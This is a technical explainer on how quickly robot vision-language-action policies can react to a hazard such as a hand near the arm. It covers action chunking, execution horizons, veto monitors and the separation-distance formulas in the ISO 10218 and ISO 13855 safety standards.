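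FASTER therefore gives each action its own schedule. Action i is finished when a fraction u of the refinement process still remains:

u(i) = (1 − (i/(H − 1))^α) · u(0)

Lu and colleagues set u(0) = 0.9 and α = 0.6. With ten steps, the first action is ready after one step, when 90% of the process remains. For H = 50, action 10 is ready after five steps and action 49 after all ten. If the chunk has a frozen prefix, the count starts at the first action after it. The policy server sends each action as soon as it is ready and refines the later ones while the robot moves. The server can stop early once it has finished the s actions the robot will run.

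The policy needs fine-tuning to work this way, and half of the training examples keep the ordinary schedule. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with chains of five tasks, the original X-VLA policy completed an average of 4.15 tasks per chain. It completed 4.09 after mixed training but only 3.11 after training on the new schedule alone.

Lu and colleagues measured inference times on a fast graphics card (RTX 4090) and a cheaper one (RTX 4060), then calculated the reaction times from their formulas. The robot ran at 30 commands per second, with the smallest s that each combination could sustain. The lower end of each range is the inference time.

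| Policy and card | Ordinary asynchronous | FASTER |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | 80–180 ms | 62–162 ms |
| π0.5, RTX 4060 | 303–637 ms | 239–505 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4090 | 114–247 ms | 45–112 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4060 | 400–800 ms | 129–329 ms |

The tenfold acceleration that Lu and colleagues claim for FASTER is a reduction in the number of refinement steps before the first action. The time to the first action fell by a factor of only 1.3 for π0.5, because the model still has to process the images and the instruction before the first step. X-VLA spends a larger share of its time on refinement, so it gained much more. Its slowest response with FASTER is quicker than its quickest response without it.

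The gain from FASTER almost disappears when a robot runs a long stretch of each chunk. At s = 25, taking 18 ms off the inference time would lower the worst-case response time from 617 to 599 ms, while cutting s to 10 would lower it to 317 ms. FASTER is most useful to a team that has already made s about as small as it can.

Lu and colleagues also tested π0.5 at table tennis, with a racket on a six-joint arm and about 14 minutes of demonstrations. Each method had 15 attempts per card. A miss scored 0, a weak return 0.5 and a strong return 1.

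| Method | RTX 4090 | RTX 4060 |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 0 | 0 |
| Plain switching | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Training-time RTC | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| FASTER | 0.80 | 0.47 |

The synchronous robot never returned a ball, so reaction time clearly matters in this task, but smooth motion matters too. Training-time RTC has the same reaction time as plain switching but moves more smoothly, and it scored 0.33 points higher on the faster card. FASTER scored 0.27 points higher than training-time RTC on that card, but with 15 attempts each, their confidence intervals overlap on both cards.

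The demonstrations in this test also taught the policy to move when a ball approached, whereas a policy trained on uninterrupted demonstrations of reaching for cups may never have seen an arm stop for a hand. The formulas give the time at which such a policy could respond, but it might process the new image, compute a new chunk on schedule and keep reaching for the cup. Lu and colleagues say that FASTER does not correct perception failures or wrong actions in the underlying policy. They advise against using such robots unsupervised around people without separate monitors and physical safeguards.

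### A veto that acts after the queue

A monitor that can block commands between the action queue and the controller does not have to wait for a new chunk. Its reaction time is the sum of the delays between an event and the blocked command. For example, the monitor might start a check every 100 ms, take 30 ms for each check, and need 10 ms to send the veto to the control loop, which acts on it at its next 20 ms step.

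| Stage | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next check | 0 ms | 100 ms |
| Check the image | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Send the veto | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Wait for the next control step | 0 ms | 20 ms |
| Total before braking | 40 ms | 160 ms |

These figures are illustrative, but the total is realistic. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) used a reaction time of 150 ms for an industrial arm monitored by a camera and a radar sensor.

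The sum doesn't include s or H, so the veto arrives equally soon whether the robot runs 10 actions per chunk or 44. An engineer can therefore choose the chunk length to suit the task without slowing the emergency response, as long as the veto acts after the queue.

Chunk length affects the response time again if the control program sends a chunk's actions in a loop and checks for messages only when the loop ends. With 25 actions per loop, a veto that arrives just after the loop begins waits 500 ms. The worst case becomes 100 + 30 + 10 + 500 = 640 ms, slightly longer than the 617 ms in which the policy could have responded by itself. At s = 44, the worst case is 1,020 ms. A test of the monitor alone would not reveal the problem, because the monitor is as fast as before.

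Slow checks also delay the response. TRIP, a monitor for VLA policies, takes about 240 ms per check. If each check starts as soon as the last one ends, the veto comes 240 ms after a hazard that appears just before a check starts, and 480 ms after one that appears just after it starts. Transmission and braking add further delay. The mean time to a veto, 360 ms, is almost the same as for replanning at s = 25, but the range is narrower (240 to 480 ms, compared with 117 to 617 ms).

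Such a monitor is useful mostly because it can reject a plan that the policy would have continued. Running two copies that start their checks 0.12 s apart would narrow the range to 0.24–0.36 s but use twice as much computation. Adding more copies cannot bring the delay below 0.24 s.

### From time to distance

During the reaction time t, the tool at the end of the arm keeps moving at its speed v. It then brakes with a deceleration a. If both are constant, it travels

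x = v·t + v²/(2a)

A tool moving at 0.5 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² travels about 63 mm in the 0.25 s it takes to stop. Each 100 ms of reaction time adds 50 mm. The formula works for both routes if the new chunk brakes as hard as a veto would, which is a generous assumption for the policy.

If the hand rests on the table 200 mm ahead of the tool, the arm must react within 275 ms to stop in time. The fast veto in the table above always does. An asynchronous policy that brakes as soon as it can would stop in time in 79% of cases at s = 10, 32% at s = 25 and 18% at s = 44. Back-to-back checks of 0.24 s would succeed in only 15% of cases, even with no transmission delay. Their mean reaction time is close to that of replanning at s = 25, but they succeed less often because they can never respond in under 0.24 s.

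Assuming a constant v can also underestimate how far the arm travels, because the arm may be speeding up when the hand appears. The remaining actions are already in the queue, so a program can use the highest speed they command as v.

The hand may also be moving towards the robot. During the reaction time and while the arm brakes, it covers v_h·(t + v/a), where v_h is the person's speed. The worst cases below use 1.6 m/s, a common design value for a walking person.

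| Route | Reaction time | Tool travels | Person travels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto after the queue | 160 ms | 143 mm | 656 mm | 799 mm |
| Replanning, s = 10 | 317 ms | 221 mm | 907 mm | 1,128 mm |
| Back-to-back 0.24 s checks | 480 ms | 303 mm | 1,168 mm | 1,471 mm |
| Replanning, s = 25 | 617 ms | 371 mm | 1,387 mm | 1,758 mm |
| Veto read at chunk boundaries, s = 25 | 640 ms | 383 mm | 1,424 mm | 1,807 mm |
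| Replanning, s = 44 | 997 ms | 561 mm | 1,995 mm | 2,556 mm |

The person covers most of the distance. The person and the robot approach each other at 2.1 m/s, so on the replanning route each extra action in s adds 42 mm to the distance they close. Slowing the robot has a limited effect because the person still covers 1.6 m for every second of reaction time.

### The separation distance in the safety standards

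Industrial safety engineers already use this arithmetic in speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that distance falls below the protective separation distance, the smallest gap that still lets the robot stop before contact.

In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the second edition of ISO 10218-2, which contains the current rules for complete industrial robot installations. Clause 5.14.5 covers speed and separation monitoring, and Annex L, which is binding, covers the separation distance. This edition includes most of the requirements of an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that this change made previously recommended methods mandatory.

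*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the ISO/TS 15066 formula as a sum of six distances. With the speeds written out, it is

S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

- v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other.
- T_r is the system's reaction time, and T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop.
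- B is the robot's braking distance.
- C is the intrusion distance, which allows for how far a body part can reach before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The first three terms are the totals in the last table. The others are margins, and C can be the largest of them. For a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything crossing it, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses C = 8·(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects as small as 30 mm needs an extra 128 mm. The robot's position error is typically 0.1 mm, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*.

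A slow arm with quick sensors can work quite close to people. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a robot speed of 0.3 m/s, a hand speed of 0.8 m/s, a reaction time of 80 ms and a stopping time of 150 ms. With 80 mm for intrusion and 20 mm for each position error, the required separation is about 0.35 m. This result depends heavily on the hand speed, which was chosen to suit a small workspace. At a hand speed of 1.6 m/s, the separation would be about 0.53 m.

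The formula also works in reverse, to give the highest speed allowed at the current distance D. Parma and colleagues write it as

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² − 2a·(C − D)) − a·T_r − v_h

They use a = 2.5 m/s², v_h = 1.6 m/s and a single margin C of 0.25 m. With their reaction time of 150 ms, the arm may move at 1.02 m/s when the person is 1.5 m away and at 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away, and it must stand still when the person is within 0.49 m. If the reaction time were 617 ms, the worst case for replanning at s = 25, the arm could move at only 0.20 m/s at 1.5 m and would have to stand still within 1.24 m, which would rule out most work at a shared table.

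Even with the shorter reaction time, the speed limit can slow the robot considerably. In simulations of 15,000 seconds, Parma and colleagues' arm obeyed this limit while a recorded person moved around it. It averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. A controller that could leave the planned path completed 994 laps, but strayed far from it. The slowdown depends on how often people come close, though. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot with learned skills that recalculates its stop zone every 0.1 s. The zone is a set of spheres around the parts of the arm, and the spheres grow as the arm speeds up. The zone added 11% to production time compared with uninterrupted running.

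The distance calculation has to use worst-case values. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls for an upper bound on reaction time and a validated lower bound on braking. In its worked example, reaction time grows by 60 ms, braking weakens to 1.2 m/s² and the allowance for sensing error rises by 0.10 m. The required distance increases by 0.956 m to about 2.86 m, of which weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m and the longer reaction for 0.156 m. A robot 2 m from a person would then be 0.86 m too close, even though its program had not changed. A heavy load or a worn brake can therefore add more to the required distance than a few control periods of delay would.

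An upper bound on response time is hard to defend when the policy has to replan. The 617 ms figure assumes that the network delay is constant and that the policy recognises the hand and responds by stopping. A veto applied after the action queue is more likely to meet a fixed limit, but only if someone has measured the delay at every stage.

A second standard, ISO 13855, covers the placement of safeguards such as light curtains. ISO (2024) published its third edition in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula:

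S = K·T + D_DS + Z

K is the approach speed, T is the overall response time including the stop, D_DS is the reaching distance (formerly called the intrusion distance), and Z covers other uncertainties. K is 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm and 1.6 m/s for a walking person. If 2.0 m/s gives a distance above 500 mm, the designer may use 1.6 m/s instead, but the result must be at least 500 mm. Anyone who measures T uses the longest of ten results.

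The 2024 edition adds a term for hazards that move, as a robot arm does:

S_M = v·T − (a/2)·t_m² + (a′/2)·t_c²

Here t_m is the braking time, t_c is the response time of the safety controls, and a′ is the acceleration the machine might still have before the stop takes effect. For the 0.5 m/s tool with the fast veto, T is 160 + 250 = 410 ms. Without acceleration, S_M is 143 mm and K·T is 656 mm, the same as in the table. The last term grows with the square of the response time, so if the arm could be accelerating at 2 m/s² when the hand appears, that term adds 26 mm for a response time of 160 ms and 381 mm for one of 617 ms.

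Where the two standards differ, ISO 10218 takes precedence for the robots it covers. Both leave gaps that matter for VLA policies. The approach speeds in ISO 13855 do not cover running, jumping or falling, and the standard protects people aged 14 and over. ISO 10218 applies to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover a robot that puts dishes in the sink of a family kitchen. Separation distances are harder to set for walking robots. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* adds the robot's walking speed to the person's and notes that the stopping time depends on the balance controller and the phase of the gait. It therefore bases its separation distance on the longest measured stop and does not present that distance as certified.

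In the case of the hand beside the cup, the person is already within reach, so the robot can't keep any of these distances. For such cases, ISO 10218-2 includes power and force limiting, which allows contact but limits how hard the robot can press or strike. A quick veto still helps because it shortens the time the arm spends pushing towards its old target.

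## Choosing how much of each chunk to run

A robot that depends on replanning can respond to a hand sooner if it runs fewer actions from each chunk. This number, the execution horizon s, is also the easiest part of the reaction time to change, because it is a setting in the robot client and needs no new hardware or training. If it is set very low, though, the robot may run out of actions, its motion may become jerky, and some policies almost stop making progress. A short horizon also does not protect people if the policy has not learned to move away from hands.

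### The possible range

The inference delay d limits s from both sides:

d ≤ s ≤ H − d

*Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) derives these limits for a policy server that handles one request at a time. The robot runs s actions between requests, so if s is smaller than d, the next request comes due before the server has answered the last one. After those s actions, H − s actions of the chunk remain. The robot needs d of them to keep moving while the model computes, so it runs out of actions if s is larger than H − d.

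For π0.5 with H = 50, a slower network narrows the range of s from both ends. The range is 6 to 44 at d = 6 and 16 to 34 at d = 16, and at d = 25 the only option is s = 25. When d is larger than 25, the robot has to pause at any value of s.

*When to Switch* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robot arm that ran π0.5 at 30 actions per second with H = 10 and s = 5. The server and network took 149 ms per call, or about 4.5 control periods, and s = 5 would just fit if that were the whole delay. But capturing the camera images took another 122 ms, which brought the full delay to 271 ms, or about eight control periods. No value of s can accommodate that delay when H = 10. The arm paused for an average of 39 ms at each call and ran about seven actions per chunk instead of five. With H = 40 and s = 20, it did not pause after the first call.

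The robot may also run more than s actions per chunk. In RTC, Black and colleagues treat s as a minimum, so the robot runs s or d actions, whichever is larger. Even if s stays at 6, a network slowdown that raises d from 6 to 16 will make the robot run 16 actions per chunk and increase its worst-case reaction time from 240 ms to 640 ms.

### Fresh images or smooth motion

Running fewer actions from each chunk (a smaller s) lets the robot act on fresher images, but it means more joins between chunks and more calls to the model. At 50 Hz, s = 10 takes five calls per second and s = 25 takes two.

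The best compromise differs between published tests. *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff* (2026) tested SmolVLA, a small open-source policy. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. The table gives success rates on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa (24 kitchen tasks).

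| Actions run per chunk | SmolVLA, LIBERO | GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | – | – |
| 2 | – | 90.2% | 47.0% |
| 4 | – | 92.6% | 56.2% |
| 8 | – | 94.7% | 61.2% |
| 16 | – | 94.1% | 59.7% |
| 25 | 71.0% | – | – |
| 50 | 53.9% | – | – |

SmolVLA did best when it replanned after every action (s = 1), while GR00T did worst when it ran the fewest actions before replanning. The policy's design accounts for some of the variation. A version of SmolVLA with a different kind of action network did equally well at s = 1 but lost 14.5 points by s = 50, compared with 22 for the original. The effect also depends on the task. When GR00T ran two actions instead of eight, its success rate fell by 13 points on moving objects around the kitchen but by 3 on turning taps and knobs.

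The best number of actions to run also depends on how accurately the arm follows its commands. Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies*, simulated an arm that inserts pegs into holes. Running six actions per chunk worked best when the arm's movements had little noise, but running two worked better than six when they had a lot.

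### What happens when objects move

Little moves by itself in those simulations, so much of the benefit of fresh images doesn't show up. Li and colleagues tested π0.5 on tasks in which the target moves. They used two simulated benchmarks, DOM and DOMINO, and three real tasks with a single arm: picking a cube from a conveyor belt, grasping a rolling can, and placing a cylinder in a cup while someone pulled the cup with a rope. The best prediction horizon was about one second, which is 25 actions on DOM and 30 on DOMINO.

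The best execution horizon differed between two versions of the same policy on the same robot. With H = 20 on the conveyor belt, the version fine-tuned for 1,000 steps did best at s = 5, with 71.1% success. The version fine-tuned for 5,000 steps did best at s = 15, with 66.7% success.

The 5,000-step version had to run more of each chunk before replanning because the arm barely moved during the first few actions. If the robot replanned during that stretch, the camera showed almost the same scene as before, and the policy predicted the same slow start again.

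The effect can be large. Suppose the first eight actions of every chunk move the arm 1 mm each and the later ones 10 mm each, at 20 actions per second with d = 3. With s = 5, the robot runs actions 3 to 7 of each chunk, counting from 0. These are all slow, so the arm advances 20 mm per second. With s = 15, the robot runs actions 3 to 17 and averages 140 mm per second. In the real tests of this version, successful trials took an average of 15.1 seconds and 61 model calls at s = 5, compared with 8.6 seconds and 12 calls at s = 15.

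Raising s fixes the slow start but delays the response to a hazard. Li and colleagues measured about 144 ms from sending an image to receiving the first action. At 20 Hz, the worst-case reaction time is therefore about 0.39 s at s = 5 and 0.89 s at s = 15. Near people, the 1,000-step version would be better, since it succeeded about as often with the shorter run.

Short runs also need asynchronous execution, which is why the synchronous policies did so badly on the belt at s = 10. A synchronous arm stops once per chunk, so at 20 Hz with a 144 ms delay it stands still for 16% of the time at s = 15 and 37% at s = 5. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in PUMA, a version of the policy with added information about how objects move. PUMA failed at short horizons when run synchronously but reached 60–70% at every horizon when run asynchronously.

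Another way to shorten a chunk is to send its actions faster. When Li and colleagues raised the rate from 20 to 30 actions per second, success on the fast belt rose from 13% to 93% for ABPolicy, which represents each chunk as a smooth curve, and from 0% to 33% for FASTER. They did not measure the effect on safety, but the arm follows the same path 1.5 times as fast, so its braking distance grows by a factor of 2.25.

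These experiments are too small to rank neighbouring values of s. Each horizon had 45 trials on the belt, so a success rate near 70% has a margin of error of about ±13 points. The comparisons between methods used even fewer trials, which also varied because people moved the can and the cup by hand. Still, s is worth tuning before retraining the policy. Li and colleagues raised the 1,000-step version's success to 64–69% at s = 10 by steering it with reinforcement learning, while setting s = 5 gave 71.1% without further training.

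### Changing s during the task

Since the best horizon varies so much, several groups choose it automatically for each chunk. In adaptive action chunking (AAC), Liang and colleagues base the choice on how certain the policy seems.

1. The policy generates 20 chunks from the same image, each starting from different noise.
2. For every future time step, the program measures how widely the 20 predictions spread. For position and for rotation it uses the entropy E = ½ · log((2πe)ⁿ · det V), where V is the covariance matrix of the samples and n = 3 is the number of directions. For the gripper, E = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p), where p is the share of samples in which it closes.
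3. The program adds the three entropies at each step and averages the totals over the first h steps, which gives Ē(h).
4. It chooses the h for which Ē(h + 1) − Ē(h) is largest, but always runs enough actions to move the arm by a set minimum.

The robot therefore runs the chunk up to the point where the predictions begin to disagree sharply. AAC ran more of each chunk while the gripper approached or carried an object, and less around the grasp. On RoboCasa, it raised GR00T's success rate from 59.7% with the default horizon to 62.0%, but a fixed horizon of eight gave 61.2%. On LIBERO, it reached 95.0%, compared with 94.7% for the best fixed horizon. On three real tasks with 20 trials each, the average success rate rose from 67% to 82%, although the baseline was the original policy rather than a tuned fixed horizon.

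AAC did worse when objects moved. In Li and colleagues' conveyor-belt tests, it never beat the best fixed horizon, and it failed on both the stationary and the fast belt. One problem was the time needed to generate 20 chunks. Liang and colleagues measured an extra 23 ms, but in the conveyor-belt tests the delay before the first action rose from 143 to 285 ms.

Li and colleagues also argue that entropy is the wrong signal for choosing how much of a chunk to run. Unfamiliar scenes and choices between equally good actions both raise entropy, but a new image doesn't resolve either kind of uncertainty. Entropy can also be low when the target is about to move. By the same reasoning, a policy with low entropy while reaching for a cup will run many actions from the chunk even if a hand is about to appear.

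Other methods learn the horizon from success and failure. Dynamic execution horizon prediction (DEHP), by Zhao and colleagues, adds a small network that takes the current observation and the predicted chunk and outputs a probability for each run length from 1 to H. Reinforcement learning trains this network while the policy stays fixed. The only reward is for completing the task, discounted by the number of time steps elapsed. Zhao and colleagues prove that this gives the same objective as ordinary step-by-step control, so the training does not favour long or short runs for their own sake.

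DEHP's gains in simulation were much larger than AAC's. Success rose from 70.3% with the best fixed horizon to 95.2% on a task of attaching a table leg, and from 71.5% to 93.2% on the peg task without added noise. For the tightest hole, with 2 mm of clearance, the network often chose to run a single action, which a real π0.5 robot with d = 6 could not do without pausing. The simulated policies also received exact object positions instead of camera images, so the gains on real robots remain unknown.

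*Continue or Replan?* (2026) trains a similar network but also rewards it for calling the model less often, which discourages needlessly short runs. Simpler methods need no training. *PACE* (2026) applies a fixed rule to the predicted chunk. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) introduces AutoHorizon and compares it with rules that stop the run when a quantity crosses a threshold. Those rules were sensitive to the choice of threshold. On a stapler-pressing task, one of them succeeded in 32% of attempts with one threshold and 60% with another. When Yu and colleagues tried PACE and AutoHorizon with π0.5 on VLABench, a simulated benchmark of multi-step tasks, success rose only from 24.6% to about 25%.

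All these methods choose how many actions to run when the chunk begins, which is a weakness when someone is standing near the robot. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that new observations then don't change the remaining actions unless something interrupts the run. AAC and DEHP also choose their longest runs in free space, where an arm usually moves fastest and a person is most likely to reach across its path.

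### Making long chunks more reliable

Yu and colleagues instead make longer runs work better. They compared π0.5's predictions with VLABench's scripted demonstrations and found that errors peak where the robot switches from one subskill to another, such as from approaching an object to grasping it. The peaks grow as chunks get longer, because the policy has to predict the switch further in advance. Errors at the switches were still about 1.3 times as large as errors for other actions at the same position in the chunk and with similar changes in motion.

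RACE first runs a single refinement step to roughly predict the coming movement. A small added network uses the result to score each action by how close it is to a switch. The policy then starts again from the same noise and generates the full chunk with these scores as an extra input. The training labels come from an algorithm that finds abrupt changes in the demonstrated motion, so nobody has to mark the switches by hand.

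On VLABench, RACE succeeded in 33.0% of attempts when the robot ran 20 actions per chunk, compared with 28.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. At 40 actions, RACE did worse than the original five-action policy. Yu and colleagues also tested a real arm on putting a bowl on a plate, with 50 trials per method. Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 36% of trials at five actions per chunk and 48% at 20, while RACE succeeded in 66% at 20. Five actions was the impossible setting on this robot, so pauses may have lowered that score.

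The longer run roughly doubles the worst-case reaction time. Running 20 actions at 30 Hz takes 667 ms, and each RACE call took 372 ms, so the robot could take about 1.0 s to react. With H = 10, the robot made a new call about every 0.27 s and could respond within about 0.5 s. Yu and colleagues warn that longer chunks leave fewer chances to react when a person enters the workspace, and they recommend separate safety monitoring.

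### When a shorter run protects people

A smaller s lets the policy respond sooner, but how it responds depends on its training. For *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 164 hours of demonstrations in which an operator controlled two robot arms while another person worked at the same table. In an early version of a waste-sorting task, the operators held the arms still when the person came close, and the policy trained on those recordings frequently collided with the person. Song and colleagues then told the operators to pull the arms back instead, and with the new recordings the policy learned to avoid the person.

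Pausing may have failed for at least two reasons. A motionless arm is still in the way, so contact could occur even if the policy copied the pause perfectly. Or the policy may not have learned to pause, since a still arm gives few visual cues about when to stop and when to continue. Song and colleagues observed the failure during development and give no collision counts.

They tested the finished dataset more carefully by fine-tuning π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 on it and comparing them with the same models fine-tuned on recordings of the same tasks without a person present. The models trained on recordings with people collided less often, and their success rates improved most on tasks where the person and the robot worked side by side. Most robot datasets contain no people, so a policy trained only on such data is unlikely to retreat from a hand, however often it replans.

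Asynchronous execution can weaken even a response that the policy has learned. Zoellner, O'Mahoney and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment*, compared two ways of predicting the same actions U. The original policy predicts them from the image o⁺ at the moment the new chunk takes over. A policy with training-time RTC predicts them from an earlier image o⁻ and the committed actions P. If o⁻ and P fully determine what the camera will see at o⁺, the average difference between the two predictions, measured as KL divergence, is

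I(U; o⁻, P | o⁺)

This is the information that the past gives about the demonstrator's next actions beyond what the image at o⁺ already shows. It is rarely zero in human demonstrations, because someone who has been reaching for a cup tends to keep reaching. A policy that receives several committed reaching actions may therefore produce a narrower range of responses than it would from the image alone. In simulated tests on RoboMimic manipulation tasks, none of which involved a person, Zoellner and colleagues' correction preserved about 80% of the original policy's success, roughly 30 percentage points more than existing asynchronous methods.

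The chance of stopping in time is the chance that the policy responds to a hand multiplied by the chance that its response would come early enough. In the earlier example of a hand 200 mm ahead of the tool, an asynchronous policy that always brakes would stop in time in 79% of cases at s = 10 and 32% at s = 25. If the policy responds to only half of the hands it sees, these figures fall to about 40% and 16%. Training it to respond to 90% of them would raise the figures to 71% at s = 10 but only 29% at s = 25.

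### Choosing s from a required reaction time

The procedure below uses the same example. The tool moves at v = 0.5 m/s, brakes at a = 2 m/s² and is x = 200 mm from a hand resting on the table. The policy has H = 50 and Δt = 20 ms.

1. **Calculate the reaction time allowed.** For a stationary hand it is t = (x − v²/(2a))/v, or 275 ms here. If the person approaches at speed v_h, it is t = (x − v²/(2a) − v_h · v/a)/(v + v_h). A person walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s from 1 m away allows only 256 ms.
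2. **Measure the delay δ.** Include image capture and the network, take the longest value rather than the average, and round up to a whole number of control periods. The example uses 120 ms, so d = 6.
3. **Calculate the largest acceptable s.** For asynchronous execution it is (t − δ)/Δt, rounded down, which gives 7. For synchronous execution it is (t − 2δ)/Δt, which gives 1, so the arm would move for 20 ms and then wait for 120 ms.
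4. **Compare the result with the possible range.** The asynchronous robot can use s = 6 or s = 7. Even at s = d the worst case is about 2δ, so this robot cannot guarantee a response within less than 240 ms by replanning. With another 100 ms of network delay, the largest acceptable s would be 2 and the smallest possible would be 11, so no setting would work. Slowing the arm helps a great deal. At 0.25 m/s the allowed reaction time is 737 ms, and with the original delay s can be as high as 30.
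5. **Try the permitted values on the real task.** Use the exact version of the policy that will run, and watch for slow starts and jerky joins. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one reliably takes about 350 trials per setting, so a small test will catch only large differences. Repeat it after any retraining.
6. **Enforce the limit while the robot runs.** If a program varies the horizon, cap the longest run it can choose. With RTC, record how many actions the robot actually runs, because a slow network can push the number above the setting.
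7. **Check that the policy responds.** Show it the hazard and see whether the arm retreats. If it doesn't do so reliably, no value of s will make the robot safe, and the response has to come from a veto that acts after the action queue.

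## Deciding when to interrupt and where the veto acts

A veto that acts after the action queue works whatever the policy does, but something has to trigger it. A monitor can screen each chunk before the robot runs any of it, or watch the scene while the chunk runs. Someone can also tell the policy in words to stop, which requires no monitor. How well each option works depends first on how long a decision takes.

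### How many actions a decision costs

A robot running at 50 Hz executes 50 actions during each second spent deciding whether to interrupt. Published decision times vary widely. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes RC-NF, a monitor that compares the motion of the robot and nearby objects with successful demonstrations and signals a problem in under 100 ms. In *Tripwire*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) measured 0.24 s for a check by a small vision-language model and 4.3 s for a decision by the AI agent in charge of the task. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) gives a median of 1.26 s for a small language model running locally. HD-Guard, a hazard detector for household robots in *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), takes 3.10 s.

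| Decision | Time | Actions run meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| RC-NF signal | under 0.1 s | under 5 |
| Small vision-language model, one check | 0.24 s | 12 |
| Local language model, one reply | 1.26 s | 63 |
| HD-Guard | 3.10 s | 155 |
| Agent's decision | 4.3 s | 215 |

In the example of the hand beside the cup, fifteen actions are still in the queue when the hand appears. A 0.24 s check that starts at that moment can remove only the last three. In the worst case of 0.48 s, the robot has run all fifteen actions and nine more from the next chunk before the check returns a result.

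The 4.3 s decision takes more than four times as long as the whole 50-action chunk. With s = 25, the robot would be eight or nine chunks further on by then, and the decision would apply to a plan it had already replaced. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* therefore recommends that deterministic monitors on board the robot enforce any time-critical rule, and that language models handle only decisions that can wait for a turn of conversation.

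### Screening a chunk before release

*Pre-VLA* (2026) places a small network between the policy and the robot. The network evaluates every candidate chunk, and if it rejects one, the policy generates another. A rejected chunk never moves the arm, which a later veto cannot guarantee. But the network only has camera images from before the chunk starts, so it would have accepted the reach for the cup, when nobody was in the way yet.

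Screening also adds to the inference delay, because the robot cannot start a chunk until it passes the screen. A 0.24 s screen adds 12 control periods and raises d from 6 to 18. For H = 50, the limits d ≤ s ≤ H − d then allow s to range only from 18 to 32, instead of from 6 to 44. At s = 25, the robot's worst-case reaction time rises from 617 to 857 ms, and even at the shortest permitted run, s = 18, it is about 720 ms. With real-time chunking, the frozen prefix also grows to 18 actions, so each new chunk has to follow more of the old plan.

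With s = 25, the robot has reached action 43 of the old chunk by the time the screen rejects a new one. The seven remaining actions last 140 ms, but generating and screening a replacement takes another 360 ms, so the arm must stop and wait. To cover one retry without a pause, the chunk must satisfy H ≥ s + 2d. For H = 50, this limits d to at most 16 and screening to at most 200 ms.

A 4.3 s screen is too slow for any setting. It would raise d to 221 and require chunks of at least 442 actions, so the robot would have to plan almost nine seconds of motion from one image.

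Screening suits quick tests of the chunk itself. A program can check 50 planned positions against speed and workspace limits with simple arithmetic, well within one control period. *ActFovea* (2026) checks whether a chunk is consistent with the camera images and the robot's current state, which is meant to catch problems such as delayed video or a chunk that has drifted from the arm's actual position. With either kind of test, the system still needs to watch for people after it releases the chunk.

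### Telling the policy to stop

The simplest way to interrupt a VLA policy would be to change its written instruction from "pick up the cup" to "stop". Even if the policy followed the new instruction, it would respond late, because the change takes effect only in the next chunk it computes. At s = 25, the delay would be 117 to 617 ms, the same as for a hand appearing in the camera image.

There is also reason to doubt that policies would obey. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, ran each of six policies with an empty instruction from 200 starting scenes in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. A robot with no instruction should hold still, but all six policies moved the arm in every episode, and they completed one of the ten tasks in 2.5% to 94.0% of episodes. π0.5 had the highest rate. SmolVLA had the lowest, but its gripper still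 went to the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes.

Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" did not keep any of the policies still, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before. But when Jang and colleagues named a different task in the same kitchen, two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T completed it in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. Given impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese", they still completed some task in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes. For these two policies, the instruction selects a task but does not control whether the robot moves. The likely cause is the training data, which pairs every instruction with a movement, and some data pipelines delete the moments when the robot stands still.

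This study tested how policies start a task and kept the same instruction throughout each episode, so the results cannot show how a moving robot would react to the word "stop". All six policies had also been fine-tuned on the same family of simulated tasks, and a policy trained on interruptions might behave differently. The study does show that an empty instruction is not a stop signal, so if an operator's "cancel" button only clears the text, the robot may carry on or start something else.

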